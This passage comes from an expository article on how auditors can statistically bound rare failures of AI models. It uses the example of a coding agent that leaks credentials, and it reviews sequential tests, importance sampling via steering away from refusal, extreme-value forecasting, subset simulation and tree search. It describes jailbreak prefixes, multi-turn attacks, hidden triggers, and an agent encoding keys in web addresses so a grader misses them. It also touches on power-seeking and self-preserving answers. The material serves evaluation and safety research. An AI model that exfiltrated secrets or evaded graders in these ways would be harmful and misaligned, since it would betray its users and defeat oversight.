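Choosing between versions creates the same problem but is easier to overlook. A company might try 100 versions of the agent's instructions, run 30,000 tasks on each and release a version that leaked nothing. If every version leaks in exactly 1 in 10,000 tasks and the results are independent, the chance that at least one version leaks nothing in testing is 99.4%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) divides the permitted error by the number of candidate prompts and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to each at that stricter level. With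 100 candidates, the company would need about 76,000 tasks without a leak on the version it picks. If it instead picked the version using one batch of tasks and certified it on a fresh batch, 30,000 tasks without a leak in the fresh batch would be enough.

Repeating a failed test and showing only the best result selects evidence in the same way. An agent at the limit passes a single test 5% of the time, but passes at least one of five tests 23% of the time. The certificate would look the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to ask how many tests the company ran.

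### Stopping when the results look good

An auditor who keeps extending a test to the next sample size in the last column of the table of leaks does not have 95% confidence overall. Suppose the auditor runs 30,000 tasks and certifies the agent if there are no leaks. If there is one, the auditor continues to 47,000 and certifies if there are no more, otherwise continues to 63,000, and so on. Each step uses a valid 95% limit, but a dangerous agent gets a new chance to pass at every step. An agent that leaks in exactly 1 in 10,000 tasks would pass at one of the first four steps about 11% of the time, and would eventually pass if the auditor never gave up. Stopping early to *refuse* a certificate doesn't cause this problem, because it gives a dangerous agent no extra chance to pass.

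*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) uses a likelihood-ratio test designed to let an auditor check the results during testing. The auditor chooses an acceptable reference failure rate $p_0$, a higher rate $q$ to exclude, and a permitted error $\beta'$. The test keeps a running score. Each clean task adds $\log\frac{1-p_0}{1-q}$ to the score, and each failure subtracts $\log\frac{q}{p_0}$. The auditor certifies the system when the score reaches $\log\frac{1}{\beta'}$.

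With a reference rate of 1 in 100,000, an excluded rate of 1 in 10,000 and a permitted error of 5%, each clean task by the coding agent adds 0.00009 to the score, each leak subtracts 2.3, and the target is 3.0. About 33,300 clean tasks in a row are enough to reach the target, and each leak adds roughly 25,600 to the number needed. With about a tenth more testing, the auditor can check the score after every task, because an agent that leaks at the excluded rate or above has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the target. This guarantee holds even if the tasks are not independent, as long as the chance of a leak on each task stays at or above the excluded rate, whatever happened on earlier tasks. If the budget runs out first, Singh treats the assessment as unresolved, which is more accurate than calling it "safe" or "failed".

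### The cost of a thin margin

No clever stopping rule can avoid a certain minimum of testing. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz published the classical limit in 1948. Suppose a procedure has to certify a system whose failure rate is $p_0$ with probability at least $1-\gamma$, and a system whose rate is $p_0+\delta$ with probability at most $\beta'$. Then the number of independent trials $N$ that it needs on the first system is, on average, at least

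$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\ge\; \frac{d(1-\gamma \,\|\, \beta')}{d(p_0 \,\|\, p_0+\delta)}, \qquad d(a\,\|\,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The function $d$ measures how easily one can tell two rates apart from yes-or-no results. The numerator depends on how reliable the verdict has to be, and the denominator depends on the gap between the two rates. When the rates are close, the denominator shrinks with the square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many trials.

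In Singh's example with simulated robots, the planners commanded two robots to come closer together than a set distance in 18 of 40 calibration episodes, a reference rate of 45%. To exclude a rate of 46%, an evaluator could use a test with a 95% chance of certifying a system at the reference rate and a 0.625% chance of certifying one at 46%. That test would need about 22,942 trials on average, but the evaluation was allocated 40.

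The same formula shows that the coding agent needs fewer test tasks the further its leak rate is below the limit. Distinguishing an agent that leaks in 1 in 100,000 tasks from one that leaks in 1 in 10,000, with a 5% chance of each kind of error, takes at least 39,600 tasks on average. If the better agent leaks in 9 in 100,000 tasks, just under the limit, the minimum average rises to about 5.1 million.

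### Repeated runs of the same task

All of these counts refer to independent trials. Repeated runs of the same task may not be independent, because whether the agent leaks may depend almost entirely on the task. Suppose an auditor has only 300 suitable tasks, runs each one 100 times and reports 30,000 clean runs. If 1 task in 1,000 contains something that makes the agent leak every time, a sample of 300 tasks would miss all such tasks 74% of the time, and the 100 repeats would make no difference. In the worst case, the auditor has 300 trials and a limit of about 1 in 100. Similarly, Singh points out that the tokens (the word fragments a model produces), video frames or correlated actions within a single episode are not extra trials.

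Repeated attempts at the same prompt can also influence one another. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, point out that when a user asks ChatGPT to regenerate a response, the new one may depend on earlier ones, and that an attacker rewrites a prompt after each refusal. There is then no single failure probability to estimate. They instead predict how many attempts a prompt will take to produce its first unsafe response, and give a lower limit on that number that holds for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. The limit is valid however the attempts at one prompt depend on each other, but the prompts have to be independent, and the testers have to set the number of attempts for each prompt before seeing any responses. Adding attempts where early results look interesting would invalidate the limit.

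### Why settings belong in the claim

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token, usually from a range of likely ones. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's responses to a single prompt at two temperatures. At 0.7 they found no harmful responses, and the lower end of their 99% interval was zero. At 1.0 they found four. This is modest evidence that the two rates differ, because if the rates were the same and each setting had equally many samples, all four would fall at 1.0 about 1 time in 16. Still, an auditor who had tested only at 0.7 would have reported no harmful responses from a model that produces them at a setting its users might choose.

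Testing with no randomness is more misleading. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) compares greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token, with repeated sampling. If a prompt has a chance $q$ of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one in $k$ independent samples is $1-(1-q)^k$. If $q$ is 1%, a greedy test may never show the harm, while a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that greedy evaluation systematically underestimates risk, with a larger underestimate for more capable models.

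The coding agent's certificate should therefore fix the temperature along with the model, instructions and tools, and state how many attempts the agent gets at each task. If the agent gets up to five, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per attempt allows up to 5 in 10,000 per task.

### Certificates over distributions of prompts

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. Chaudhary and colleagues certify models for bias. They take a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, add the same random prefix to each, and send them to the model. A bias detector compares the responses and labels the set as biased or unbiased. After many independent draws of the prefix, the Clopper–Pearson method gives limits on the probability that a set with a random prefix gets unbiased responses.

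Some of their prefixes are random strings of tokens. Others mix pieces of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A third kind slightly alters a jailbreak after it has been converted to the numbers the model processes. The jailbreak prefixes easily produced biased responses. Chaudhary and colleagues call their certificates average-case because nobody has shown that these prefixes are the worst possible. A different choice of prefixes or detector would produce a different certificate for the same model.

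*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary et al., 2025) extends the approach to conversations, in which an attacker can work up to a harmful request through a series of innocent-looking questions. A benchmark of 20 conversations with five questions each can reveal at most 20 failures, but its 100 questions can form up to 10 billion five-question conversations. Wang and colleagues link questions with similar meanings in a graph and generate conversations by moving through it. In one version, the attacker moves closer to the harmful target when the model answers and steps back when it refuses. A judge model decides whether any response revealed the target.

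For the worst model, the lower limit reached 70%, which means that, with 95% confidence, at least 70% of conversations from one of these distributions would contain a catastrophic response. In these tests, Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were the safest and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 the riskiest, though developers have since replaced these models with newer ones. The researchers built the conversations from a collection of harmful requests, so the 70% does not estimate how often ordinary users would get such a response. Wang and colleagues also read an interval that starts at 0.4 as meaning that at least 40% of the possible sequences can cause harm, which follows only if every sequence is equally likely.

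*BEAVER* (2025) computes firm limits on the risk for each prompt without sampling responses, so it needs statistics only for the choice of prompts. For each of five models, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts in one adversarial privacy distribution were risky.

These studies mostly certify that models are unsafe, which takes far fewer samples than certifying that they are safe. A few hundred conversations are enough to show that a failure rate is above 40%, but almost useless for showing that it is below 1 in 10,000. *Lumos* (2025), a system for writing such specifications, includes an example that checks a model's answers to questions about which drug treats one disease but is unsafe with another. The example specifies 1,000 samples, and even if every answer were correct, the error rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. In one of the experiments by Nazeri and colleagues,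 Microsoft's Phi-4 model gave no harmful response to a question about explosives at any temperature, yet the upper limits on the rate of harmful responses were around 26% because the budget of 1,000 tokens allowed only about a dozen responses.

### The older argument about extreme reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software reached the limits of testing decades ago. The target in civil aviation was fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this rate amounts to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The target is reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems, but it is difficult to show that a system meets it.

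In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long the tests would take. A system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failure on a 10-hour flight fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, which is over a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion by a different route. They start from a prior belief meant to represent ignorance about the failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is then

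$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t},$$

so there is an even chance of lasting as long again. On this reckoning, a coding agent with 30,000 clean tasks behind it has an even chance of another 30,000, and a 0.3% chance of getting through all 10 million without a leak. A stronger prior belief would give a better figure, but something other than the test would have to justify it.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose engineers repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the expected time. Common faults show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired version must come largely from a new period without failures. The same applies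 to the coding agent's auditor whenever the company patches a leak.

Another idea is to combine several imperfect safeguards. If the agent leaks in 1 in 10,000 tasks and a filter on outgoing traffic misses 1 leak in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives 1 in 10 million, or one expected leak a year, from two fairly small tests. But the multiplication is valid only if the filter is no more likely to miss this agent's leaks than the leaks it was tested on. If the agent's leaks are mostly the kind the filter misses, the combined rate could be close to 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli made this objection to aircraft software that runs several separately written programs and takes a vote on their outputs. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.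 Experiments can show that safeguards fail together, but showing that they almost never do takes as much testing as showing directly that the combined failure rate is extremely low.

The argument had some effect on practice. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level. The standard also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

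AI developers can run large numbers of tests more easily than aircraft engineers can. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could demonstrate extreme reliability for a system that gets inputs rarely and can be tested quickly, but a flight computer handles 10 or more inputs a second. A coding agent is nearer to the favourable case. If each task took 10 minutes, 10,000 copies of the agent could finish 30 million tasks in three weeks.

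The tasks and the grading are harder to supply. The company's agent handles almost 30,000 tasks in a day, but 30 million would take it three years, and the company's usual mix of real tasks would probably have changed by then. The company could generate artificial tasks instead, but it would have to show that they resemble the real ones. The grader would also have to search 30 million logs. Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

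## Estimating failure rates too low to test directly

Bounding the coding agent's expected leaks at one a year would take about 30 million test tasks without a leak. When an event is too rare to wait for, statisticians can make it more common in a way whose effect they can calculate and remove from the estimate, or they can extrapolate from near misses.

Whether the agent leaks depends on which task it gets and which tokens the model picks while working on it, both of which vary by chance. Importance sampling and tree search deal with random token choices on a single prompt, while subset simulation mainly varies the prompt. Extreme-value forecasting measures the model's randomness on each of many prompts, then extrapolates to a larger number of prompts. Tree search gives a lower bound on the failure rate, and the other three give estimates. None of the four gives the upper bound that the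 company's certificate needs, so they can supplement clean tests but not replace them.

### Importance sampling

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always took its most likely token. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 responses were sampled for each request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

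Measuring these rates by brute force took over 3 million responses per model. Importance sampling needs far fewer. The tester builds a less safe version of the model, called the proposal, and samples responses from that instead. Each response then gets a weight that corrects for how much more often the proposal produces it than the original model does. For a prompt $c$ and $k$ responses $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the proposal, the estimated probability of harm is

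$$\hat{P}(\text{harm} \mid c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the response under the original model, $q$ is its probability under the proposal, and $h$ is 1 if a judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response 1 time in 100,000, and the proposal gives it 1 time in 10. Each such response then has a weight of 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 from the proposal would contain about 100 of them, so the formula gives 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the original model's rate. A sample of 1,000 from the original model would have about a 1% chance of containing even one.

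Angell and colleagues build their proposals with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. To make a model comply with harmful requests, they take the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a direction associated with refusal, then remove part of that direction. Removing more of it makes harmful responses more common but moves the proposal further from the original model, which makes the importance weights more uneven and the estimate noisier. To limit this, they blend in the original model's token probabilities and can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

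With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally matched brute-force estimates from 10,000. Across their experiments, which also covered flattery and invented facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out every request for which brute force found no harmful responses, so it is weak evidence about rates well below 1 in 10,000, where the method would be most useful. One estimate for the model Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, far too low to check with 10,000 samples. The brute-force estimates are also noisy. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give an estimated rate of 1 in 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540.

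Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request, so an auditor who studies only that wording can miss a much higher risk from paraphrases. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful paraphrase.

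The method also requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it on single replies from models that do not reason before answering, but a coding agent may call its model many times in a single task, with tool results in between. Angell and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the importance weights across the turns of a conversation, but they have not tested it.

#### When the proposal misses a kind of harm

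The formula is correct on average only if the proposal can produce every harmful response that the original model can. Weights correct for responses that appear too often by counting each one less, so they can't account for harmful responses that the proposal never produces.

Suppose that on one task the coding agent can leak a key in two ways (all figures invented). In 1 run in 100,000, it pastes the key into a public bug report. In 10 runs in 100,000, it sends the key to an outside server, encoded in a web address. The true leak rate is 11 in 100,000. The auditor builds the proposal from examples of careless bug reports, so the proposal pastes the key in 1 run in 10 and never encodes it. After 1,000 runs, the estimate would be about 1 in 100,000, which is 11 times too low. The auditor could not detect the error from the results, because the roughly 100 leaks would have similar weights,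 which would make the estimate look precise, and a repeat would give nearly the same number.

Blending in the original model ensures that every response is possible, but may not help at realistic sample sizes. If half of the runs came from the original agent, an encoded leak would occur in 1 run in 20,000, and a sample of 1,000 would miss it 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, a single encoded leak would have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to about 1 in 500. The average over many repetitions would be right, but an auditor who ran the exercise once would probably report 1 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues blend the two models token by token, which can make a neglected kind of response even rarer.

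The auditor could build separate proposals for bug reports, web addresses and other known routes. That would reduce the problem, but only for routes someone has thought of, and the judge would also have to recognise an encoded key.

### Extreme-value forecasting

Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure on one prompt, but the company's agent will handle 10 million tasks a year, and the riskiest is unlikely to be in any test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a much smaller sample to try to predict how risky the worst prompts in a large deployment will be.

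One method starts with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows the behaviour in question. This gives more information than a pass or fail, because a thousand clean responses look the same whether the prompts had a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1 billion chance of producing the behaviour.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. They then assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the score and the logarithm of $n$ lie on a straight line:

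$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b, \qquad \psi_n = -\log(-\log Q(n)).$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to the size of the deployment.

In an invented example, an auditor measures the coding agent's leak probability on 1,000 tasks. The probability is $10^{-5}$ on the riskiest task and $10^{-6}$ on the tenth riskiest. Extending a line through these two points multiplies the exponent by 5/6 each time the number of tasks grows tenfold.

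| Number of tasks | Leak probability of the riskiest task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 780 | Forecast |
| 10 million | 1 in 260 | Forecast |

The forecast for a year's work is that the riskiest single task will have about a 0.4% chance of a leak. The company would also want to know the chance of at least one leak during the year, which depends on all the tasks together:

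$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i).$$

Jones and colleagues estimated the combined risk across prompts by drawing probabilities from both the measured range and the forecast tail. They found that this risk can be high even when no single prompt is very risky.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues calculated, without sampling, the probability that each prompt would lead the tested model to give one particular harmful sentence. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

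The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten.

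Jones and colleagues also tested whether Claude would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of developer instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than the good one. They caution that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

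#### What must hold in the tail

Extrapolating with a straight line requires assuming that the line also holds for prompts nobody has tested. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three known patterns, and the line is right for only one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues justify this choice by its fit to their data and by analogy with language models' predictable improvement with more training, but they do not prove that it holds for every behaviour.

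The ten highest scores also have to come from the same part of the distribution as the prompts that will cause trouble later. Any method that extrapolates from ordinary prompts will miss hidden triggers that those prompts don't contain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 in 100,000 of the agent's tasks contains an unusual file that makes it leak every time. A test set of 1,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of containing no such file, and the auditor would then fit the line to unrelated tasks. The forecast could look excellent while the agent went on to leak about 100 times a year because of these files alone.

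Like the bound from clean tests, a forecast holds only if the test prompts match those in use. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of prompts between testing and use. They note that real attackers adapt and people find new uses for models as abilities improve. Their largest extrapolation was about a factor of 1,000, but going from the auditor's 1,000 tasks to a year's work requires a factor of 10,000. They also leave uncertainty ranges to later research, so an auditor cannot attach a confidence level to a forecast like the one in the table.

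Forecasting can be combined with importance sampling, because measuring a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues estimated the probabilities for 7,725 paraphrased requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but it is easy to extrapolate to a group only a little more than twice as large.

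### Subset simulation

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. It needs a severity score for each response, such as its length if the worry is that the model will run on endlessly. A small version would work like this:

1. Draw 200 random prompts and score the responses.
2. Keep the 20 prompts with the most severe responses. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold, which about 1 prompt in 10 reaches.
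3. Make small random changes to those 20 prompts, rejecting any change that drops the response below the threshold, until there are 200 prompts again. The rule for proposing changes keeps these prompts in the proportions they would have if one drew from the original distribution and discarded everything below the threshold.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold each time, until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the severity that counts as a failure.

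The failure probability is the product of the shares that passed each step. If $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ are the events of reaching the three thresholds and $F$ is the failure, then

$$P(F) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\,P(F_3 \mid F_2)\,P(F \mid F_3).$$

With three levels at 0.1, followed by a last set in which 30 of 200 prompts cause the failure, the estimate is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times \frac{30}{200} = 0.00015,$$

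or about 1 in 6,700. This takes 740 responses: 200 at the start and 180 new ones at each of the three later levels. Random testing would need about 200,000 responses to find 30 failures.

#### RareTrap

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to language models under the name RareTrap. To make small changes to a prompt, which consists of separate words, RareTrap describes each prompt by 200 random numbers. A fixed formula converts these numbers into a string of 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small second model, the surrogate. A slight change in the numbers changes few tokens or none. RareTrap needs only the tested model's responses, so an outside auditor could use it on a commercial model.

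They measured two costly behaviours: writing at least 20,000 tokens and repeating the same text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to an estimated 1 in 3,000 prompts, and RareTrap needed 3,700 responses to produce this estimate. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of these failures, GPT-5.4 used its whole token budget on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

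Eshra and colleagues warn that these figures are "controlled reference measures, not … estimates of deployment prevalence". The prompts are strings of tokens that need not form sentences, and few users would type them. The measured rate also depends on the surrogate used to build the prompts. One Nemotron model wrote 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but for only 0.9% of prompts built from another model's vocabulary. The figures are better suited to comparing models on the same prompts. With one common surrogate, the rates for ten open models ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

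In each of four comparisons with ordinary random testing, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from random testing. The paper claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by these checks, and mentions that tied scores can bias the result. The prompts at each level are variations on the same few seeds, so they are not independent, and an auditor cannot apply the Clopper–Pearson formula, which assumes independence, to the last count.

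For the coding agent, the auditor would need a distribution of realistic tasks that allowed small changes, and a severity score for leaks. Because a leak either happens or does not, the score would have to count steps towards one. The agent might get one point for opening a file of credentials, two for copying a key and three for contacting an outside address while holding the key. If the agent mostly leaks in some other way, such as uploading a log that contains a key, the search would concentrate on the wrong tasks and could give too low an estimate, much as importance sampling can with a poor proposal distribution.

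### Tree search

Nazeri and colleagues look for harmful responses that sampling would miss. For a fixed prompt and settings, a model's possible responses form a tree in which each branch is a choice of token. The model assigns a probability to each choice, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path.

In an invented example, a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99.9% of the time and "Sure" 0.1% of the time. After "Sure", it goes straight on to harmful content 20% of the time, so this path has a probability of 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.0002. If the search finds another harmful path with a probability of 0.00005, the probability of a harmful response is at least 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. Most of the tree is still unexplored, but the remaining paths can only raise the total, because none has a negative probability. This lower bound holds even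 if the search was badly designed, and it needs no confidence level because the tester calculates the probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample.

The search can stop as soon as a partial response is harmful, provided nothing the model writes afterwards can make it harmless. Nazeri and colleagues build this condition into their definition of harm. It fits a credential leak well, since an agent cannot take back a key it has sent, but it fits some written answers less well, because a sentence that looks dangerous on its own might turn out to be part of a warning.

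The full tree is far too large to explore, so the search follows only selected branches. Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to find a direction associated with harm. The search then favours branches that are both likely and close to that direction. If the direction is poor, the search finds fewer harmful paths and the bound is lower but still valid.

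In experiments with a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, while the search usually found some. When Llama 3.2 3B was asked about explosives, the best lower bound on the probability of a harmful response was about 6 in 10 million. For Phi-4 it was about 3 in 100 trillion. In one case, the search revealed a failure that random testing would almost never have found. Harmful content followed when the model picked "IAA", a meaningless token that was improbable but always among its ten most likely choices.

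The harm label in several of these experiments was crude. A response to the question about explosives counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, whether or not the information was usable. The bounds are exact for the probability that a response meets that rule, which may differ from the probability that it is harmful.

#### Refuting a claim and supporting one

A lower bound can disprove a claim. If the company said that its agent would never leak on a given task, any positive lower bound would refute it, even 1 in 100 trillion. To test a claim about the rate across many tasks, the auditor multiplies the lower bound for one task by that task's share of the agent's work. Suppose one routine request accounts for 1 in 1,000 of the agent's tasks, and the search shows that the agent leaks on it at least 20% of the time. The overall rate is then at least 2 in 10,000, so the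 company's claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 is false whatever happens on the other tasks.

A lower bound cannot show that the claim is true. A result of 3 in 100 trillion means the true rate is at least that, so it could be 1 in a billion or 1 in 10. The auditor could get an upper bound from the same tree by counting every unexplored branch as harmful. But in the example with "Sorry" and "Sure", the search has not explored what follows "Sorry", so the upper bound would be close to 100%. A very small lower bound after a long search may be mildly reassuring, but only if there are separate reasons to think the search would have found the main harmful paths.

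Tree search would be harder to use on the coding agent than on a chatbot, because the tree would have to include whatever the agent's tools return, such as the contents of a web page, and the auditor would seldom know how likely each result is. One solution is to fix the tool results in advance, which gives a bound for that sequence of results.

### Choosing a method

Before using any of these methods, the company should find out what it can estimate from its own records. In deployment simulation, which OpenAI uses before releasing models, testers take recent conversations, remove the old model's reply and have the new model write another. They then count how often the new replies show each kind of misbehaviour. Because the prompts and the model's choices vary roughly as they would in use, this frequency estimates the rate after release.

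According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at data from real use. OpenAI's post on the study reports that when the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

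Simulating deployment was less useful when rates changed little between models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the simulation with assuming that the previous model's rate would continue. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The replayed conversations also contain earlier replies from the old model, which the new model might not have written. This could matter more for a coding agent, whose early actions determine what it sees later.

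Deployment simulation is still ordinary sampling, and Eshra and colleagues point out that it becomes less precise as events become rarer. Even after 1.3 million independent replays without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 430,000. A blog summary, *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate the method can measure in practice. A coding agent that leaked in 1 of every 200,000 tasks would leak 50 times a year if it ran 10 million tasks a year. User conversations are also private, and OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually cannot share them with outside auditors.

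| Method | What varies | Result | What the auditor needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Real prompts and the model's choices | An estimate, or an upper bound from the clean-test formula | Recent records of real use | Use changes after release, or failures are too rare to appear |
| Importance sampling | The model's choices on one prompt | An estimate | The model's weights | The proposal almost never produces one kind of harm |
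| Extreme-value forecasting | Prompts, each with a measured probability | An estimate | Token probabilities, or many responses to each prompt | The worst prompts are unlike any in the sample |
| Subset simulation | Prompts from a constructed distribution | An estimate | Responses and a graded severity score | The prompts are unrealistic, or the score leads away from the main failure |
| Tree search | The model's choices on one prompt | A lower bound | Token probabilities and activations | Readers take a tiny lower bound as evidence of safety |

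For the claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000, the company can replay 30,000 recent tasks and needs none of the special methods. If it wants to claim fewer than 1 in 10 million, replay will not be enough, and the other methods are most useful for finding evidence against the claim. The auditor might use tree search or importance sampling on tasks that already look risky, such as those where the agent handles keys and has network access. Forecasting could then indicate whether the risk is likely to grow over a year's work. A bad result from tree search would rule out the claim if the task were common enough, while a bad estimate or forecast would be a reason to fix the agent or test it further.

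Even if all the results were good, the company's clean tasks would give an upper bound of only 1 in 10,000. The company could report the lower estimates beside that bound, naming the proposal, prompts or severity score each one relied on, but it could not claim an upper bound of 1 in 10 million with 95% confidence.

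## From test results to the probability that the system is dangerous

The coding agent's bound of 1 in 10,000 assumes that the grader notices every leak, but real graders miss some. For the broad claim that the agent has no hidden goal, a grader has no events to count. The auditor has to judge the agent as a whole, starting from a belief, formed before the tests, about how likely a hidden goal is.

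### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.8, so it flags 80% of leaks and misses the rest. An agent that leaks in a share $p$ of tasks then produces flagged leaks in a share $0.8p$. If the grader flags nothing in 30,000 tasks, the auditor has a limit of 1 in 10,000 on flagged leaks. The limit on all leaks is higher:

$$p \le \frac{1}{0.8} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1.25}{10{,}000}.$$

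At that limit the agent would leak 1,250 times a year instead of 1,000. To bring the limit back to 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need 37,500 clean tasks.

If the auditor has only estimated the sensitivity, that estimate may also be wrong. The auditor could establish with 97.5% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 0.8, then use 97.5% confidence for the clean tasks as well. The two 2.5% chances of error add up to 5%, and the limit rises to about 1.5 in 10,000.

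A clean test doesn't bound the leak rate if the grader's sensitivity is unknown. If the grader catches 1 leak in 1,000, a clean test of 30,000 tasks only bounds the leak rate at 1 in 10. If it catches none, the agent could leak on every task and still pass. The sensitivity also has to hold for the kinds of leaks this agent produces. A grader that catches 80% of keys pasted in plain text may catch none that the agent has encoded.

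Overall accuracy is a poor guide to sensitivity. If 10 of 10,000 tasks contain a leak, a grader that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time but misses every leak. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a similar problem in a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car's planned move is safe. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two misses, but a coarser log might record only a total of four errors. They find that coarser logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

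Labels are harder to get when a monitor intervenes. If the car brakes and nothing happens, a reviewer has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to judge whether it was necessary. The company would have the same difficulty with a filter that blocks the agent's outgoing messages. Salako and Muhammad's method assumes the reviewers' labels are correct, so it does not account for mistakes in that reconstruction.

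### Bayes' rule for a system that passes

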